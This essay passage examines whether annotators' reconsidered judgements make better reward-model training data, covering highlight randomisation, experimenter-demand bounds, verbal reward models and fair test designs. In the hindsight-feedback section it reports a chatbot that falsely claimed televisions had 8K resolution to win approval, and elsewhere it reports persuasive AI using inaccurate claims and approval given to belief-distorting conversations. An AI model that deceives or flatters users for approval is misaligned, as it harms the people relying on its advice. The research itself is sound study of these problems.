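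A review should also leave annotators free to change any of their answers, keep them all, or reject the rule that the answers break. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered these choices without making any of them the default. If annotators lack this freedom, the form can cause the revision. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, told students who ranked the options in a cycle to put tied options in any order. Some of the resulting rankings probably hide ties, which a reward model would treat as real preferences.

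A person who keeps a cycle hasn't necessarily rejected the rule against cycles. Students who declined to rank the options gave "I don't know which option I prefer" as the reason 45.6% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the options seeming equally good and 13.8% for ranking being too hard. Suggestion can also influence people who are free to choose. The hundred annotators could have reversed any of their choices, and 70 reversed the highlighted one.

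Random highlighting deals with that problem. Suppose the page highlights each of the three choices for a third of the annotators, and they respond as before. For each choice, (70 + 15 + 15) / 3, or about 33%, of the annotators then reverse their answer. The three original majorities all fall to 67%, so the pooled data still contain the cycle and the scores are equal again.

The table is based on the assumption that annotators with a real reason to give up "C over A" reverse that choice whatever the page highlights, and that the other annotators divide 70, 15 and 15 as before.

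| Annotators with a reason to give up "C over A" | Score gap if every page highlights it | Score gap with random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 1.35 | 0.58 |

Without random highlighting, a developer who found a gap of 0.86 could not know that nobody had a reason. Random highlighting also lets the developer measure the highlight's influence. In the original example, 70% of people reverse a choice when the page highlights it and 15% do so when it highlights a different one, a difference of 55 percentage points.

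This comparison can measure the highlight's effect on a group, but it can't identify which individuals were affected. Of the 70 annotators who reversed "C over A", about 15 would presumably have reversed it without the highlight, and their rows look exactly like those of the other 55. Randomising also can't reveal the influence of anything that stays the same on every page, such as a heading that calls the choices contradictory.

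Herweg and colleagues showed people all their choices on an axiom at once so that those choices, rather than the experimenter's framing, would serve as the arguments. A developer who does the same should still shuffle the order, because people may think the last choice on the page is the one that broke the pattern.

### Testing whether the revision lasts and extends

To find out whether a revision lasts, the developer can ask the annotator again weeks later, without showing her any of her earlier answers. Expecting everyone to repeat the revised answer would be too strict, since in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had not been through any review repeated only 68% of their preferences between replies after three days.

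That figure gives a rough baseline for the 70 annotators who switched to A over C. If they hold the new preference as firmly as people hold ordinary first judgements, about 48 of them should choose A at the retest. If the review had no lasting effect and they prefer C again, only about 22 should. The retest also needs a comparison group that never had the review, to show how many people would have moved from C to A anyway.

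The retirement study's main comparison was less strict than this. Students' final answers agreed across the two sessions more often than their initial answers did, but they gave each set of final answers after a review. If both reviews nudged them in the same direction, agreement would rise even if the first review's effect had worn off completely. The initial answers from the second session are the better test of whether a particular revision lasted.

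A retest can't show whether a preference came from a good reason, a habit, or a false record of what the person chose.

A harder test is whether an annotator's stated reason predicts her choices in new cases. Suppose she switches to the more accurate reply about the old dog's food and explains that accuracy should come first when a mistake could do harm. The developer can write 20 new comparisons in which her reason predicts one choice and her first judgements predict the other. Some should involve warm but careless medical advice, for example, and others low stakes, where her reason doesn't call for putting accuracy ahead of warmth. If she chooses as her reason predicts in 16 of the 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, since random choices would match the predictions at least 16 times only about 0.6% of the time.

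A reason with sensible exceptions will predict an annotator's judgements less accurately than a crude rule, so the developer shouldn't simply prefer whichever annotators are most predictable. The test also reveals little about where the reason came from. An obliging annotator who was led by the review to put accuracy first could still apply that reason very well to new cases.

Asking for the reason changes the procedure. Benjamin and colleagues review two papers in which people wrote down reasons before making a risky choice. In one, this removed the difference between the choices people made when the options were worded as "lives saved" and when they were worded as "lives lost". In the other, it reduced the difference in three experiments without removing it. Neither paper analysed the reasons. Other research has found that explaining oneself can make people worse at problems that depend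 on sudden insight and at choices based on feeling. An annotator judging jokes might do better to choose first and explain later, or not at all.

### Testing for pressure

An annotator may change her answer because she thinks the developer wants her to. The developer can hardly hide the purpose of a review that is meant to show her a contradiction. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead pressured participants openly, in both directions, to see how much their responses changed.

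They illustrate the danger with an invented person who can give away part of $10. He would give $4 whether or not the recipient knew about the choice. When the recipient knows, he guesses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, he guesses that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher sees a difference of $5 where the real difference is zero. Assigning people to the two versions at random doesn't help, because the versions themselves give rise to the guesses. The same applies to a comparison of first and reconsidered judgements:

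observed change = real change + (effect of pressure during the review − effect of pressure at the first asking).

To put limits on these effects, de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks, such as investing, sharing money and working for pay. In the weak version, they told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version they said "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less. If a is what people would do without any pressure, then

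a₋ ≤ a ≤ a₊,

where a₋ is the average under pressure to do less and a₊ the average under pressure to do more.

With the weak signals, the distance between a₋ and a₊ averaged only 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost nothing in unpaid work to 0.29 when people decided how much to return to someone who had trusted them with money. With the strong signals, it averaged 0.6 and reached 1.06 in one task. The signals had about the same effect whether the choices were imaginary or involved small sums of real money, so the retirement study's use of imaginary money isn't in itself a reason to suspect more pressure there.

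For the repaired cycle, the developer could tell half the annotators that most people are likely to reverse "C over A" and the other half that most are likely to keep it, as long as each statement is true of the group that sees it. De Quidt and colleagues also kept their signals honest by referring only to participants who saw the same instructions. When 70% of people make a choice, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points. If the annotators were as sensitive as the participants in an average task, the limits around 70% would be roughly as follows.

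| Signal | Annotators who reverse "C over A" | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 67% to 73% | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Strong | 56% to 84% | 0.48 to 1.46 |

These gaps assume that the remaining annotators split evenly between the other two choices. A stays first in every case, because it needs only more than a third of the annotators to reverse "C over A". But this test would miss the fault in the review if every page had the same highlight. The test measures how people respond to the developer's stated expectations, but they may reverse the highlighted choice simply because it caught their eye.

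The limits hold only if the open signal is stronger than any pressure the review already exerts. A mild remark about what researchers expect may be too weak if the review page describes someone's choices as contradictory. The method can also fail if too many people do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants, or if they have learned to second-guess researchers. De Quidt and colleagues found that people generally complied. They also suggest repeating a few questions with a signal at the end of a study to identify the participants who are most easily swayed.

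Later work on ordinary experiments is reassuring. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could change a study's conclusion by pushing two groups in opposite directions. Across four well-known effects and three pools of participants, they found no evidence that strong signals removed or reversed any of the effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact appears limited and that good design normally deals with it.

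Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless call these effects the central limitation of every method that helps people see how their choices break an axiom. The two views are compatible, because participants in most experiments have to guess what the researcher hopes to find, and they may not try. An annotator who is shown her own contradiction has much less to guess. None of the eleven tasks asked people to revise an inconsistent answer, so a developer should measure the effect in the review itself.

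Presenting arguments for both sides reduces one obvious source of pressure. If the page gives the annotator reasons to drop "C over A", it should also give her reasons to keep it and drop another choice.

The arguments are difficult to balance because they may differ in strength, in length or in how strongly they hint at the writer's own view. Benjamin and colleagues point out that nobody can easily tell which side exerts more pressure. People's ratings of the arguments don't settle the question. In a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, participants rated the argument against the independence axiom as more compelling in an Allais problem, yet most of them made choices that obeyed the axiom. A developer should therefore look at what annotators choose after reading both arguments, and swap the order in which the arguments appear.

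Swapped-answer checks test whether an annotator's explanation is connected to her revision. Some time after the review, researchers can show her the opposite of the change she made, as if it were hers, and ask her to explain it. If she objects, she at least remembers what she decided. If she defends the false answer as fluently as she would have defended the real one, her explanation is poor evidence that she had a reason for the revision.

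Passing this check is evidence of memory and attention more than principle. Someone who reversed a choice only because the page highlighted it may still remember doing so. The check can also do harm, because a false record may create the preference it describes. The developer should run it on a small sample, tell those annotators about the swap afterwards, and keep any later answers about the same replies out of the training data. It should also come after the open demand signals, because people who have discovered a deception are likely to second-guess everything else.

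A revision may pass some of these tests and fail others. Bernheim and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared three ways of identifying choices that people could improve. They looked for specific misconceptions, asked people how confident they were, and checked whether the same pattern appeared in a related task where it was clearly a mistake. The three methods identified different choices and supported conflicting conclusions about how much risk people really want to take. Counting the tests passed would hide disagreements like this, so it is more useful to consider which test bears on the cause the developer suspects.

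### A tired annotator with a simpler rule

After 40 comparisons, an annotator starts choosing whichever reply is shorter, and her preferences stop forming cycles. Some people in the kidney study also came to rely on fewer facts, and it was unclear whether they had grown bored or worked out what they cared about.

A rater who favours short answers because she thinks people want them would do well on most of the tests for principled revision. She gives the same ranking whichever choice the page highlights, and repeats it weeks later. Her reason predicts her choices in new cases almost perfectly. She needs no encouragement from the developer to favour short answers, so its signals in either direction may barely change her rankings.

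Finally, the developer can test whether she accepts the rule once she sees what it leaves out. After a proper break, they can give her comparisons in which the shorter reply omits something serious, such as a warning not to drink alcohol with a medicine. If she picks the longer reply and says that of course the warning matters, her rule was a shortcut, and her earlier answers are probably a better guide to what she wants. If she considers the warning and still prefers the shorter reply, the rule may be her real view, though the developer may have other reasons not to follow it.

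The timing of her choices provides another clue. If she applies the rule because she is tired, it should appear late in each session and fade by the start of the next, whereas a settled view should persist across sessions.

### An annotator who learns a fact

A user asks how to clean a mouldy shower. One reply is cheerful and suggests mixing bleach with vinegar, while the other is dull and suggests bleach alone, with the window open. An annotator picks the cheerful reply, then changes her answer after reading that bleach and vinegar together give off poisonous chlorine gas.

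Her answer is a clear case of principled revision, although it isn't a reconsidered judgement in the narrow sense because she has learned something new. The change depended on the procedure, since she would have kept her first answer without the note about chlorine, but the risk of poisoning the user is hardly an arbitrary reason to change it. The same reason applies to new cases, such as advice to mix bleach with other acidic cleaners.

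If she has forgotten about the gas three weeks later, she may pick the cheerful reply again, and a retest without reminders could wrongly count against her. The developer should remind her about the gas, without mentioning her earlier answers, before concluding that the revision didn't last. Everyone else who judged the pair should have the same information, or the dataset will record a difference in knowledge as a difference in taste.

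Less decisive facts need more care. In the loan example, the brother's past gambling and the fact that he has stopped are both relevant, but telling the annotator only one of them is arbitrary. The developer can give different annotators the facts in different orders and record each annotator's answer only after they have seen all the facts.

### An annotator who borrows the interviewer's words

An annotator compares a blunt reply and a kind reply to a question about lending money to a brother, and first prefers the blunt one. An interviewer then asks which reply is more empathetic. She says that the blunt one "lacks empathy", switches to the kind one, and uses the word "empathy" in every later explanation.

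She may have guessed what the interviewer wanted to hear. But the word may also have helped her recognise something she had half noticed and couldn't describe. The philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Someone might enrol in a music class because he suspects that classical music has a value he can't yet hear. At first he has to rely on his teacher's enthusiasm and vocabulary. Callard calls his reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value he doesn't yet fully grasp, and argues that acting on such a reason can be rational.

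A developer who discarded every revision that people explained in someone else's words would lose some that reflect real learning. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly says that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones.

Randomly varying the interviewer's wording would help show whether it affects how annotators revise their judgements. Half of the annotators could hear a question about empathy and the other half a question about treating the user as an adult. If the first group moves towards the kind reply and the second towards the blunt one, the wording is influencing their choices. If both groups move towards the kind reply, the mention of empathy isn't the cause, though something else in the interview might be.

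To learn about this annotator, the developer has to retest them weeks later with new replies and an interviewer who uses neither phrase. Some of the replies should open with "I'm so sorry to hear that" and then ignore the user's problem. An annotator who has only picked up the word will probably call these replies empathetic, while one who has learned to notice whether a reply responds to the person will mark some of them down.

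## What happens when reward models are trained on reflective answers

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to interview people about how an AI agent should behave, then used each conversation to predict that person's judgements of new behaviour. They wanted a separate reward model for each person because a single model trained on everyone's answers can override minority views.

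### From a conversation to a reward

Their main study used a simulated farm, a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and garbage. Four agents each own a quarter of the grid. Participants judged whether one of them, the blue agent, behaved respectfully. The conversation had four steps:

1. The system sorts recordings of the blue agent into groups of similar behaviour and shows one typical recording from each group. The participant says whether the agent was respectful, and why.
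2. The language model suggests which features the participant seems to be judging by, and lists others they could consider. The participant explains why each one does or doesn't matter.
3. A participant whose view has changed goes back and revises the earlier answers. To save time, the researchers allowed this only once.
4. The system finds the recording it is least sure about and asks the participant to judge and explain that one too.

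To choose the recording in the last step, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|,

using the probabilities the language model gives to the two labels. Probabilities of 55% and 45% give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 95% and 5% give 0.1, so the system would ask about the 55% case.

No further training follows. The language model, GPT-3.5, receives the whole conversation and a new recording drawn in text characters. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model.

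The researchers tested it on 21 people at the University of Waterloo. Another nine people judged what a driverless car should do when every option harms someone. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, 20 of which the researchers used to test the predictions. In the main baseline, GPT-3.5 received the same number of explained examples, chosen in the same way, but no discussion of features. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person.

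| Method | Farm | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the discussion | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

In the farm study, accuracy is averaged across the scenarios the participant called respectful and those they called disrespectful, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 9 percentage points higher with the reflective conversation than with the baseline (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). The gain in the driving study was 12 points, but with nine participants the interval is wider, from 4 to 27.

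Pooling everyone's labels failed in the farm task because people meant different things by "respect". One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own quarter, while three others each used seven features. People agreed more in the car task, and the pooled network did well there.

### Reflection or richer input

The reflective conversation both made participants think about features they might have overlooked and gave GPT-3.5 more of their words to work with. If someone who has never cared about garbage says so when asked, the reward model can now ignore garbage, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

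Much of the gain probably came from the extra words, because only 7 of the 21 farm participants and 1 of the 9 driving participants went back to revise their answers. If the one driving participant had produced that group's whole average gain of 12 points, their accuracy would have had to rise by 108 points, which is impossible. The seven farm participants would each have needed to gain 27 points to account for their group's average gain.

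Some people may have changed their minds without going back. In interviews, several farm participants said the suggested features had made them rethink what respect meant. But Blair and colleagues also report that the method helped people whose opinions were fixed, which they take as a sign that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. That would be useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that reconsidered preferences are better.

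People leave things out when they describe what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), participants wrote prompts about their taste in content and rated how well the prompts covered their preferences. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw test cases. A guide that asks about missing features could fill such gaps without changing anyone's mind.

A developer could isolate the effect of reflection by hiding the conversation from the reward model. Half the participants would have the reflective conversation, and the other half would have an equally long chat about something else. Both groups would then label the same scenarios, and the developer would train identical networks, one on each group's labels. Any difference between the networks would have to come from how the conversation changed people's answers.

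Blair and colleagues collected all 50 labels after the conversation, so their results can't show how well the reward model would predict what participants thought beforehand. Participants may also have tried to stay consistent with what they had just told the system. The 2023 study warns of a similar problem, because its participants could look back at their earlier answers while labelling test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition where it differed from those answers, but couldn't check whether they did.

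The conversation in the driving study also took about 18 minutes, while 30 labels would take about 7 minutes at the pace participants labelled scenarios. A network trained on those labels was 14 points more accurate. Participants gave these labels after the conversation, though, so the network may have benefited from it too. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a newer model might get much more from the same conversation. Blair and colleagues leave tests on chatbot responses to future work.

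### When the guide persuades

Suggesting what people might care about can lead them to care about it. This is a particular risk in the farm study because GPT-3.5 both suggested the features and later used them to judge behaviour. If a participant adopts a feature that GPT-3.5 can easily recognise, the reward model becomes more accurate even if the feature matters little to her.

Language models can be very persuasive when people ask them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn cash bonuses.

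The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. One that was limited to the debaters' message length and speed made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A guide that asks short questions and makes no factual claims should be safer, but short messages alone don't make it safe, since the trained debaters still moved opinions by almost 10 points.

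Five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. An annotator who labels responses straight after a persuasive conversation is therefore labelling them when its influence is near its peak, and a reward model trained on her labels would preserve a view that she may soon drop.

Unlike Blair and colleagues' guide, these systems were instructed to persuade people on political questions. The experiment shows what a guide could do, so there is reason to vary the guide's suggestions at random and test for drift.

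### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave judges something new to consider, namely what happened after the user followed the chatbot's advice. In their main example, a shopper asks a chatbot which television to buy. The chatbot can see every product's features and the shopper can't. Liang and colleagues scored the result by the shopper's utility:

- 0 if she buys nothing
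- −1 if the product lacks a feature she needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid

A shopper who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shoppers whose judgements supplied the training data. It chose the better of two chatbot conversations. In the standard version, it chose straight after the conversations, while in the hindsight version it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the shopper wanted.

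Training on immediate judgements made simulated shoppers more satisfied but worse off, with their average utility falling below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight judgements raised both satisfaction and utility.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the judge's expectations. Someone who judges immediately must predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favourable by exaggerating. If the outcome comes from a simulation that ignores the sales talk, exaggerating gains the chatbot nothing. By their analysis, this holds even if the simulation uses the chatbot's own knowledge of the world, though training on an inaccurate simulation could still lead it to give bad advice.

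Next, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots, each trained on a different kind of verdict. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
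| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. The experiment is less direct evidence about reward models because its chatbots learned from the comparisons without a separate reward model, though some of the simulated tests did use one.

### New facts and old contradictions

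The shoppers who lowered their ratings had learned a fact about the television, but what they wanted hadn't changed, because the researchers had told them which feature to look for. In contrast, an annotator who reviews a cycle in her answers learns only how those answers relate to one another.

A fact about the television also shows which way to revise a judgement. For example, anyone who needs 8K resolution should think less of advice to buy a television without it. The contradiction in a cycle of preferences doesn't show which way to revise them.

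Liang and colleagues' simulated judges gave a single verdict after seeing the outcome, so they had hindsight without revising anything. A developer could likewise tell annotators that a reply contains a dangerous dose before they make their first judgement. The results are therefore a good argument for informing annotators, but they offer little support for pointing out contradictions.

The televisions' features were fixed, so luck could not make a bad choice look good, as it can when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

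### Chatbot answers, two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of earlier and later judgements on real chatbot answers. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations. It prompted them again when they opened a related email, a sign that they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations both times, about 44 hours apart on average.

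Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of the five reported qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if none of the qualities had really changed.

The participants' explanations are more informative. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised his accuracy rating after reading papers on the subject. Like the shoppers, these people had learned something new. They also rated single conversations instead of choosing between responses, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on the ratings.

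No published study seems to have compared a reward model trained on people's first judgements of chatbot responses with one trained on the same people's reconsidered judgements. Wu recommends that annotators commit to explicit criteria before choosing, but his experiments didn't test whether this produces a better reward model.

### Why reconsidered answers are easier to predict

A developer who made that comparison could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose annotators' first judgements match what they want 70% of the time, with random errors. A bad review then convinces all of them to choose the longer response, which they want in only 60% of pairs. Given enough data, a reward model trained on first judgements learns what people want, and one trained on reconsidered judgements learns to favour length.

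| Tested on | Trained on first judgements | Trained on reconsidered judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements | 70% | 54% |
| Reconsidered judgements | 60% | 100% |
| What people want | 100% | 60% |

The 54% is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, since a first judgement favours the longer response either correctly or by mistake.

If the developer tests each model only on the kind of answer it learned from, the model that favours longer responses scores 100% and the other scores 70%. This is because the review made people's answers follow a regular pattern, which is easy to predict whether or not the answers are right. Testing both models on both kinds of answer reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. If people really did want the longer response, and some distracting feature had swayed their first judgements, the top two rows would be the same and only the bottom row would change.

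Something similar can happen when annotators learn a labelling scheme. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 people labelled messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing a reference set. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65% to 92%. *DeliChess* warns against reading the higher figure as independent agreement, because it shows how people responded to the reference.

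A test can also be biased towards first judgements. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help with, 15 times each. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important of four features, slightly ahead of the effort of writing the email, but of the two, only effort predicted their choices. A rule that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for one with weights drawn from behaviour.

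Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from what people do instead of asking them. But in their test, they treated people's quick choices as the correct answers. If people had neglected urgency in those choices and would have regretted it when a deadline passed, the rule based on their stated reasons would have scored lower even though it was right.

### A fair test

For a fair test, the developer could collect first judgements on one set of response pairs, then randomly split the annotators into two groups. One group would review their answers, while the control group would answer the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. The developer would then train three otherwise identical reward models, one each on the first, repeated and reconsidered judgements, using only the chosen and rejected responses. If one group's data also included explanations, any difference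 between the models could come from the richer input rather than from reconsideration.

The developer should then test how well each model predicts all three kinds of answer from new annotators on new prompts, and report accuracy separately for pairs on which people changed their answers. If a review changes only 10% of answers, the models will agree on most pairs, and overall accuracy won't show much of the difference between them.

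The third row of the table needs evidence from outside the annotation. Each reward model could pick the best of several responses for new users, who wouldn't know which model had picked it. Where the result can be checked, such as whether code works or a television suits the user, the developer can use that as evidence. For personal advice, the developer could ask users weeks later whether they regret following it.

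Users' immediate approval isn't a good substitute for their reconsidered judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. In feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

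News recommendations offer a precedent for the whole design. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained a separate model on each kind of answer and tested both models on new people. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles.

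| | Model of actual preferences | Model of ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Neither model won on every measure, so which one is better depends on the measure. Feeling better off is also close to what people probably meant when they said what they would ideally read, just as enjoyment is close to what they actually wanted. The developer should therefore choose the outside criteria before seeing any results, and include at least one that doesn't resemble either question. These people also never reviewed an earlier answer, so their ideal preferences aren't reconsidered judgements.

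If 30% of users regret the advice picked by one reward model and 25% regret the advice picked by the other, the test would need about 1,250 users per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A sample of 100 users per chatbot was enough for Liang and colleagues because their gap was 41 points.

### Nine quick judgements or one reconsidered one

Even if reconsidered judgements do better in a fair test, they could be a poor use of money, because the developer could have bought more first judgements instead. Suppose a first judgement is right 70% of the time and a reconsidered one 90%. If errors are independent, the majority of seven first judgements is right 87.4% of the time and the majority of nine 90.1%, so it takes nine first judgements to match one reconsidered judgement.

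Blair and colleagues' participants took about 15 seconds per label, so nine first judgements of one pair would take about 2 minutes 15 seconds. Having one annotator judge the pair and then review that judgement saves annotator time only if both steps together take less than that. Review has an advantage when chatbot responses are long, because the reviewing annotator has already read both responses, while each of the nine annotators would have to read them for the first time.

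But a developer training a reward model can spread first judgements over different pairs. The information in an answer that is right with probability p, when either response is equally likely to be the better one, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This comes to 0.12 bits for a first judgement and 0.53 for a reconsidered one, about 4.5 times as much. If the reward model can use all of that information, a reconsidered judgement is worth collecting only if it takes less than about 67 seconds. Majority voting needs nine answers because it discards the margin. A 9 to 0 vote is much stronger evidence than a 5 to 4 vote, but both produce the same label.

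A majority vote cannot correct an error that every annotator makes. Suppose a fluent mistake misleads all annotators on the same 15% of pairs, and each annotator is right about 82% of the time on the rest. A single first judgement is still right 70% of the time, but a majority can't be right on more than 85% of pairs, however many people vote. One reconsidered judgement that is right 90% of the time would therefore be more accurate than any majority vote of first judgements.

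Reviews can also produce shared errors. If each reconsidered judgement is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three will be right 97% of the time. If the review page leads everyone to the same mistakes, the majority will still be right only 90% of the time.

The 70% and 90% figures are invented, and measures of repetition, such as the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can't replace them because people can repeat a mistake. To estimate the real rates, a developer needs pairs where the better response can be established independently of the annotators' answers, for example by having a pharmacist check a dose. Rates from those pairs may not apply to questions of tone, which nobody can check this way.
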